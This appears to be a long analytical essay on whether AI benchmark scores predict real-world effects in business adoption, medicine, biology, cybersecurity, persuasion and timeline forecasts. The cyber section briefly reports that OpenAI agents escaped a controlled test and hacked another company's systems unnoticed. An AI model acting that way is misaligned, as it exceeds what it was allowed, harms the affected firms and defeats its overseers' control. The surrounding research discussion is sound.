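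The U.S. Census Bureau's earlier and later figures on AI use aren't comparable because the question changed (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", which leaves out uses such as marketing or bookkeeping. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has led it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two surveys with the new wording put use at 24.2% and 25.0%. There was no big jump, but the wording could still have hidden a small rise or fall.

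The survey is a poor test of benchmarks because a yes covers very different levels of use. A firm where one person asked a chatbot for a slogan counts the same as a firm that has handed its customer service to AI agents. The question's examples also included machine learning and voice recognition, which many firms used long before chatbots. A firm's answer also stays the same if it replaces a weak model with a much better one.

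Spending data suggest that most of Anthropic's recent revenue growth came from existing customers using AI more. The share of US firms using AI rose by about two fifths in less than eleven months, while Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which measures the change in existing customers' spending, was 900%, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard. If this figure compares the third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, existing customers spent nine times as much, which would account for almost three quarters of the increase in revenue.

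Small businesses show the same difference between using AI and relying on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners, in which 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024. But only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the owners had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, which probably explains why their rate of AI use is so much higher than the rate in the Census data.

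### Productivity and jobs

Most firms that use AI report little effect from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

One reason could be that people weren't using AI much. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI halved the time this work took, it would save them 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. With so little use, even a model with twice the benchmark score could hardly have a noticeable effect on a firm's productivity, though other staff may use AI more than executives do.

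Executives might also miss small effects. Those surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If AI had already produced a third of that gain, few of them would have been able to tell. The study also came out in February 2026, so it can't reflect any effect of models released after that.

Employment is even harder to connect with benchmarks, because a useful technology can either raise or lower it. Suppose AI increases output per worker by 10%. If lower prices increase a firm's sales by 5%, it needs about 4.5% fewer workers. If they increase sales by 15%, it needs about 4.5% more. Unchanged employment could mean that AI did not raise productivity, or that sales grew by about as much as productivity.

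Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, small-business owners who use AI mostly say it has been good for their business. According to The Tribune, 84% of them reported no change in their workforce because of AI, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them.

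Comparing occupations in which AI improved by different amounts would be more informative. If scores on GDPval's accounting tasks rose sharply while scores on its nursing tasks barely changed, a researcher could check whether employment in the two occupations diverged afterwards. However, GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The researcher would also have to rule out other explanations. For example, if technology companies laid off programmers because borrowing had become expensive, and coding scores rose in the same year, the layoffs would look like an effect of AI.

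### Useful tasks that people don't give to AI

Wan and colleagues looked for unused potential more directly by comparing what AI could do with what people ask it to do. They used their simulated workers to estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step of a task, then checked whether the task accounted for at least 0.0025% of work-related conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website.

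The simulation predicted a time saving of at least 25% on 7,159 tasks, but people used Claude little or not at all for 5,681 of them (79.4%). For example, it predicted that chatbots could help online merchants work out their revenue and expenses and help architects summarise the clauses of construction contracts, but people rarely used Claude for either task.

People used Claude for about 21% of the tasks with large predicted savings and, assuming the comparison covered all 18,796 tasks in the government's database, about 5% of the others. So a measure of what models can do helps predict where people use them, even though most of the predicted potential goes unused.

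The 79.4% probably exaggerates how much potential people are missing, because it leaves out use of ChatGPT and every other chatbot. The cut-off can also miss use in rare occupations. If conversations were spread evenly over all 18,796 tasks, each task would get about 0.0053% of them, only twice the cut-off, so a task that few people do could easily fall below it even if all of them use Claude. The savings are also simulated rather than measured.

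Better estimates of capability can also make the unused potential look smaller. An older method asks a language model to judge each task against a fixed list of things that AI can supposedly do, such as "data analysis". By that method, in 68.7% of occupations, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. A newer method, step-by-step simulation, lowers that share to 46.6%. Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore reflect researchers' overestimates of what the models could do.

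Obstacles such as privacy and proprietary systems led the simulation to predict small savings on tasks other than the 5,681 unused ones. They don't explain why those 5,681 go unused, because the simulation predicted that a chatbot would help with them despite any such obstacles.

### Whether slow adoption explains the gap

Wan and colleagues think the tasks are unused because technologies with many applications usually spread only as firms develop the skills, workflows and organisation to use them well. They also cite *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisational and regulatory factors create a gap between what AI can do and its impact.

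If these factors are the main constraint, more realistic benchmarks won't predict impact much better. An insurer's claims department might be ready to use a model today, but its lawyers might need a year to approve it and its managers another year to change how claims move between teams. A perfectly accurate test built from the department's own claims could show that the model does the work well, and the insurer would still see no benefit for two years. Changing the tasks or grading method wouldn't reveal the delay, because it doesn't depend on the model.

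The best argument against calling adoption slow is how quickly customers have started paying. You and Bye say that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster, and that it's extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue to more than double it in a year. The two companies' combined revenue run rate rose from $2.1 billion to $105 billion in just over two and a half years.

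AI revenue can grow rapidly from a tiny base and still have only a small effect on the economy. The generative AI market is around a thousandth of the size of the world economy, according to You and Bye. Even if customers gained $5 for every dollar they spent, the benefit would be about half a per cent of world output. It would also be concentrated in firms that spend heavily on AI, so most executives could truthfully report no effect. Firms can also start paying for AI much faster than they can reorganise work around it, so better models could raise AI revenue long before they raise productivity.

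The timing of revenue growth gives some evidence about which constraint matters more. You and Bye distinguish progress, where better models bring in more money, from diffusion, where more people find uses for existing models. If diffusion were the main driver, revenue should keep rising fairly smoothly between major releases. If progress were, revenue should jump when models become good enough for a valuable new use.

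AI companies' revenue has grown roughly in jumps. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, and its run rate reached $1 billion in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed another threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. Demirer and colleagues also found a sharp rise in developers' output on GitHub after that release. Model quality was therefore probably a major constraint in software, while slow adoption may matter more in work such as architecture or accounting.

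Thresholds would also limit what a general index can predict about revenue. The Epoch index rose by similar amounts in 2024 and 2025, but revenue grew much faster in 2025, and the index alone couldn't have predicted that difference. A benchmark could do better if it identified the level at which a model starts to save its users time. The break-even point for GDPval, a win rate of about 28%, is a crude estimate of that level. Researchers could test such estimates by checking whether spending in an occupation starts to rise soon after models cross the predicted level.

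## Benchmark scores and outcomes in health, biology, cybersecurity and persuasion

Revenue is a poor measure of impact when the outcome that matters is a correct diagnosis or a crime. In such fields, people also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is safe to release, so a misleading score could lead to harm or keep a useful tool off the market.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read about a medical problem, such as a sudden and very severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four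 other doctors listed the plausible conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, which did not use the models, chose the right action about as often as the people who did, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

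Information went missing in both directions between the person and the model.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when tested alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's final answer (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

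Participants often left out important symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Participants were bad at picking out the correct ones, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

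The ranking of the models also changed from row to row. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Three models are far too few to estimate predictive validity, but the model that scored highest when tested alone was Llama 3, and its users did no better than GPT-4o's.

### Whether a more realistic test would have helped

Bean and colleagues also checked whether two kinds of benchmark could predict which scenarios people would struggle with. One was an exam of 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The other used simulated patients. One language model played the patient, asked another for advice, and then answered the same questions as the human participants. This is close to the comparison of old and new benchmarks that nobody seems to have run for paid work,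 but it mainly compares scenarios rather than models.

The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Results from simulated patients were slightly better at predicting people's choice of action. With GPT-4o, if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did about 10 points better. The relationship was weaker with the other two models and could be due to chance. The simulated results did not predict how well people named conditions with any of the models.

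Some of this is noise, because the exam had only about 24 questions per scenario, which gives a score of 80% a standard error of about 8 points, and the researchers ran only ten simulated patients for each combination of model and scenario. But the simulated patients also behaved unlike people. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Adding a conversation made the test more realistic, but the simulation left out much of the human variation that caused the failures.

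The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it's unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked better questions could recover some of the missing symptoms, and one that explained why it preferred a diagnosis might help people choose between its suggestions. Exams like MedQA measure neither skill, so future models could help people much more without scoring higher, and a higher score might not benefit users at all.

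### The same model in a clinic

GPT-4o seems to have been much more useful in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which gave half of its clinicians a tool called AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes an important section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record to GPT-4o in the background. It then shows a green tick for no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning for a serious problem, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

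Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By these figures, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error every 18 visits and about one treatment error every 14 visits.

A test of GPT-4o alone could not have predicted both this result and the one in Oxford's trial, because the two trials used nominally the same model with different users and software. Penda's clinicians knew which symptoms to record, and the tool read the record without being asked. An earlier version, which clinicians had to consult by clicking a button, was used in only about 60% of visits, and clinicians often ignored its advice even when it was right. The later version had a larger effect once Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

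Medical training alone doesn't explain the difference. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was quick. Reasoning models are better at difficult health questions, but they take longer to answer, and their advice would often have arrived after the clinician had told the patient what to do. A medical benchmark that ignored speed would therefore have ranked a less useful model higher.

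The true benefit may be smaller than measured. The doctors judged errors from the written record, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller records. The biggest improvement, a 32% fall in errors in taking the patient's history, is what we'd expect if some of the measured benefit came from better note-taking. Several of the researchers also work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

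The evidence that the AI improved patients' health is weaker than the evidence that it reduced errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The relative reduction of about 12% was similar to that in treatment errors, so the study may have been unable to detect a real benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so whether they feel better is an imprecise measure of the care they received.

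Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, compared with 13% fewer in the doctors' grades. Many realistic benchmarks now rely on language models as graders, and relying on one here would have made the tool look considerably better than the doctors' grades did.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By 2025, the best language models outperformed experts on written biology tests, including questions about planning experiments and diagnosing failed ones. Officials and AI companies worried that models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks on five tasks without instruction.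 All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Three of the tasks made up a core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced people's chances of completing the sequence by about three quarters or more than doubled them.

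After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The result suggests that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 86%. People with AI also tended to get further, with a higher success rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The steps come in sequence, so anyone who gets ahead early is more likely to be ahead later, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

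The results were far below the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. They clearly overestimated how many beginners could do the work, since only 5.2% of the AI group finished and the 95% interval around that figure reaches only about 13%. But they may not have overestimated how much AI helps, because the trial can't rule out their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely.

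Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models' high test scores didn't lead to more success. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on handling equipment and judging things by eye, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. On one task, the models often gave wrong information. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

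This trial measures the level gap at one date, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. The models came from mid-2025 (GPT-5 arrived partway through the trial), and both the models and people's skill in using them have probably improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Measuring a change in completion rates would take a much bigger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Tracking how far people get would probably be more practical than counting how many finish.

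### Cyber skills and cyber incidents

Models' scores on cybersecurity tests have also risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that on the cybersecurity version of its capabilities index, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so abilities that only a few companies could offer in the spring were available to everyone by the autumn.

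Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase between the two polls in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

That's some evidence against a sudden wave of attacks on ordinary people, but the polls could have missed a large increase. A separate poll by the same partners, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents. If the incident polls were about that size and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, an increase would have had to be about 1.9 percentage points to be statistically significant. In a country with about 265 million adults, that's 5 million more people.

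Polls are even worse at detecting rare, severe harm. If an attack seriously harmed 10,000 people, a random sample of 2,000 adults would have less than a 10% chance of including even one of them. Counting the people affected also ignores how badly each was harmed. Suppose 10% of adults lose $200 each to online crime, for a total of about $5 billion. A single attack on a payment network that cost $10 billion would do nearly twice as much damage, but if the network's owners and insurers bore the loss, the share of adults reporting an incident might not change.

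Online crime was already so common that some measures of it have little room to rise. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), 92% of US adults said they encountered attempted scams at least once a month. Even a tenfold increase in scams could raise that share by only 8 points, which is the same problem a saturated benchmark has. Money lost per person would be a more sensitive measure.

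Timing could also matter, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and AI companies can restrict what their own models will do for them. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, they would match Claude Fable 5's cyber skills only around the end of 2026, well after the September poll. Companies can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Better attack skills might therefore lead to more incidents, fewer, or about the same number, even if the tests measure those skills perfectly.

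In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This shows that the skills work outside a test. A poll of the public would have missed the attack, because the victim was a company and people can't report an attack they don't know about.

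The breach proves that such an attack is possible, but we can infer little from a single case about how often attacks like it will happen or whether models with higher scores are more likely to carry them out. Researchers could check the scores more fairly by letting several models attack copies of real company networks, with the owners' permission, and counting the serious weaknesses each model finds. This would measure ability under realistic conditions without waiting for crimes, though it wouldn't show how many criminals would use the models.

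### Measuring persuasion by donations

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can hold a real conversation and then observe what the person does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, the last of which used money as the outcome.

Participants in that experiment chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI was clearly more effective. It is less certain that the AI was more than three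 times as effective, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

This design avoids the main problem with benchmarks, since nobody has to assume that a score predicts donations. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the experiment. The participants were paid volunteers giving away part of a small bonus, and they might be much more careful with £100 of their own. Canvassers might also do better face to face, or with people who already trust them.

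The other three experiments were more like a benchmark, measuring how far a conversation moved people's agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale. AI moved it 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it had consistently performed best on these attitude tests. Since it was the only model that asked for donations, we don't know whether models that are better at changing opinions are also better at raising money. Earlier research found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

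The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). A benchmark in which judges compared single arguments of equal length would probably have missed the advantage, even with realistic topics and judges.

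AI seems to have become more persuasive over time. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and more recent studies in which some systems matched or beat ordinary members of the public. These studies used different tasks and opponents, so they can't show how fast persuasiveness rose or whether it kept pace with benchmark scores. Repeating the donation experiment with each new model would show both.

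Such a series would also need follow-ups, because most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A charity that collects the money straight away can rely on the immediate result, but a political campaign that talks to voters ten months before an election should expect a much smaller effect.

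## What a changing link means for forecasts

Researchers can repeat the donation experiment with each new model, but not with models that don't exist yet. Someone forecasting AI's impact in 2028 usually extrapolates a benchmark score and then converts it into a real-world effect. The conversion gets less attention than the score, although it can affect the forecast more.

### From a score to an effect

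The forecaster extrapolates the score, estimates what share of passing work people can use and how many tasks they will give to AI, and multiplies these three numbers by the time each usable result saves.

Suppose models pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks today and will pass 80% in two years. If half of the passing work is usable in both years, usable work rises from 30% of tasks to 40%. If the usable share instead rises from half to 70%, usable work reaches 56% of tasks. The next table adds adoption and assumes that each usable result saves 30% of the time a task takes.

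| What changes | Score | Usable share | Tasks given to AI | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (today) | 60% | 0.5 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Score | 80% | 0.5 | 20% | 2.4% |
| Score and usable share | 80% | 0.7 | 20% | 3.4% |
| Score, usable share and adoption | 80% | 0.7 | 40% | 6.7% |

A forecaster who predicted the score perfectly but held everything else constant would expect a saving of 2.4%, when the true figure is 6.7%. If she also estimates the usable share, adoption and time saved, her errors multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, her answer could be wrong by a factor of about two.

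The table also treats the steps as unrelated, though they probably aren't. People tend to start by giving AI the tasks it does well, as Wan and colleagues' comparison with Claude use suggests. As adoption spreads to less suitable tasks, the usable share could fall even while models improve.

### What happens when the conversion changes

If the gap between scores and usable work is closing, past ratios of usable work to scores are too low, and effects will arrive sooner than forecasts based on them predict. In the example, if the score rises by 10 points a year and the usable share stays at 0.5, usable work reaches 40% in two years. If the usable share also rises by 0.1 a year, usable work reaches 40% in about ten months.

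This extra speed can't last, because the usable share can't exceed 1. Once the share has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, further increases can add at most another 43% to usable work. A forecaster who extrapolates the total from a period when the gap was closing will therefore predict too much growth later on.

A widening gap has the opposite effect. If the usable share falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while the score rises from 60% to 80%, usable work rises only from 30% to 32%. This could happen if developers optimise for the test.

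Changing the benchmark can make the gap between scores and usable work seem to close or widen even when the models stay the same. Suppose a forecaster's models score 60% on her test and do 30% of tasks usably, so the ratio of usable work to score is 0.5. If she switches to a harder test on which they score 20%, the ratio rises to 1.5, as if the gap had closed. An easier test on which they score 90% would lower it to 0.33, as if the gap had widened. She can avoid this mistake by running the same models on both tests and calculating a separate ratio for each.

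A forecaster has to avoid discounting a benchmark score twice. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index already judge whether a client would accept the work, so it would be wrong to halve those scores because maintainers reject half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

### Converting task length into automation

METR's time horizon seems easier to convert into a real-world effect than a percentage score, because it measures the length of tasks in human working time. But a forecaster still has to decide what length corresponds to the effect she cares about. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, tries to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

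*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes how this forecast changed in three months. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues had added new models and switched to a new version of METR's test, on which the time horizon grew faster. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

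A simplified calculation shows how much each change might matter. It starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Doublings needed | Time until the automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 years | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 year | 11.0 | 44 months |

The faster trend moves the forecast date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another 6 months earlier without any change in the scores. The group's own model gives earlier dates, partly because it allows growth to speed up. But the required horizon is a guess, and the group later wrote that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

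If the "messiness tax" keeps a model's time horizon at work two doublings below its horizon on the benchmark, the delay is eight months at the faster rate. Starting from one hour, the benchmark horizon would reach a month of work (160 hours) in 29 months, and the horizon at work would reach it in 37. If the tax also doubled every year, the horizon at work would double only every six months and would take 56 months to reach a month of work. The tax therefore makes a large difference to a long-range forecast only if it grows.

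### Converting scores into revenue

By August 2026, the group wanted alternatives to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two, one of which converts the Epoch Capabilities Index into the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. They found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or

revenue = current revenue × 10^(increase in index / 15)

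The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so this relation would turn $65 billion into $6.5 trillion in two years. But the AI Futures Project expects growth to slow soon, and its median for the current rate is 5 to 7 times a year, which would give $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Both projections use the same score forecast and differ only in how they convert it to dollars.

The tenfold relation is also hard to confirm. It is closer to Anthropic's growth than to that of the largest developer. The largest developer's run rate grew fivefold in a year, from OpenAI's $13 billion in August 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion. Over the same period, the index rose from GPT-5's score of 150 to 161, the AI Futures Project's estimate of the current level in mid-August 2026. Revenue therefore grew about ninefold per 15 points. But GPT-6 Astra scored 166 less than three weeks later, which lowers the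 rate to about 4.5-fold. The estimate depends heavily on the end date because the index jumps when a company releases a model.

Later revenue figures support the decision to assume slower growth, but only weakly, because they cover a single quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, it would multiply by about 4.7 in a year, which is slightly below the group's range.

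The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the relation leaves out profit margins and how much computing power companies use to serve customers. It also leaves out the spread of existing models to new users. You and Bye think revenue would keep growing for a while even if model progress stopped tomorrow. They estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic passed $300 billion a year in combined revenue and capabilities then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue would then more than triple while the index stayed the same, so no fixed number of dollars per index point could describe the growth.

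You and Bye also calculate that threefold annual growth would make frontier AI as large as today's world economy in about six years. They call this a naive calculation, not a reasonable forecast. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, hopes that a point translates into revenue but does not treat this as established.

### Extrapolating the effect itself

The group's preferred method mostly avoids converting scores. It extrapolates uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so that

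months remaining = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These medians give 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which leads to a date of May 2028.

This approach is sensible when the link between scores and effects is unstable, but effects are much harder to measure than scores. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 something like a lower bound for current uplift, based on METR's second experiment with developers. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, using 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030, and using 4 would move it to autumn 2027.

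The three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

Those forecasts were out of date within three months. In November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that guess, AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so it was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

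Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their August model gave this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They infer that uplift has been rising by a larger factor with each index point, as it would if the gap were closing. Extrapolating this change gives December 2027 if staff reports of their own productivity are accurate, and July 2027 if all the speed-up happened in the past year. The dates differ only because they assume different past conversions from index points to uplift.

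METR measured the acceleration largely by benchmark scores, so this evidence shows faster progress only if a point on the index still means what it did before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for faster progress is also much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only public models, someone could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

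Personal productivity can also rise much more than final results. In METR's investigation, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress had roughly doubled. They may have exaggerated, but bottlenecks could produce the same pattern if AI sped up only about 55% of the work that determines progress. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that progress had risen as much as reported productivity would have greatly overestimated it.

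Some commentators agree with the direction of the new forecasts but not with how far they go. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can replace human researchers by the end of 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

### Why economists' forecasts differ so much

Wan and colleagues contrast two predictions. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of about 0.9% to 1.6% to GDP over a decade, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts to about 0.12 percentage points a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could enable sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, which would make the economy between 2.6 and 6.2 times as large after ten years. Amodei's statement is about what AI could make possible, so it isn't quite the same kind of forecast.

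Acemoglu's formula for productivity gains doesn't include benchmark scores. Merali adds model progress to it by reducing task times by 8% a year, starting from workers who are already 81% more productive with AI. With his treatment of savings corrected as above, the formula gives a gain of about 7%. Removing the five years of model progress would lower that only to 5%. Adoption makes a much larger difference in this calculation. Merali assumes that using AI is profitable on every affected task. If firms used it on only a quarter of them, the gain would fall to 1.8%, close to the top of Acemoglu's range.

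The formula can't produce Amodei's numbers. If AI did every task in the economy for free, the gain would be 57%, which is labour's share of costs. Spread over a decade, that is about 4.6% a year, though the formula isn't accurate for changes this large. Faster growth requires something the formula leaves out, such as AI that speeds up research and so keeps raising productivity. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes this effect. It argues that existing estimates of growth from AI are generally conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI is mostly counted as ordinary information technology. If AI is different, the old relation between technology and growth will understate its effect, as in the closing-gap example.

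Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median member of each group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official forecasts of 1.7% to 2.0%. The researchers also asked what would happen in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

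Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. AI experts predicted 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Both groups were imagining the same AI, so their forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about how capability turns into growth. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, but it is still far below Amodei's figures.

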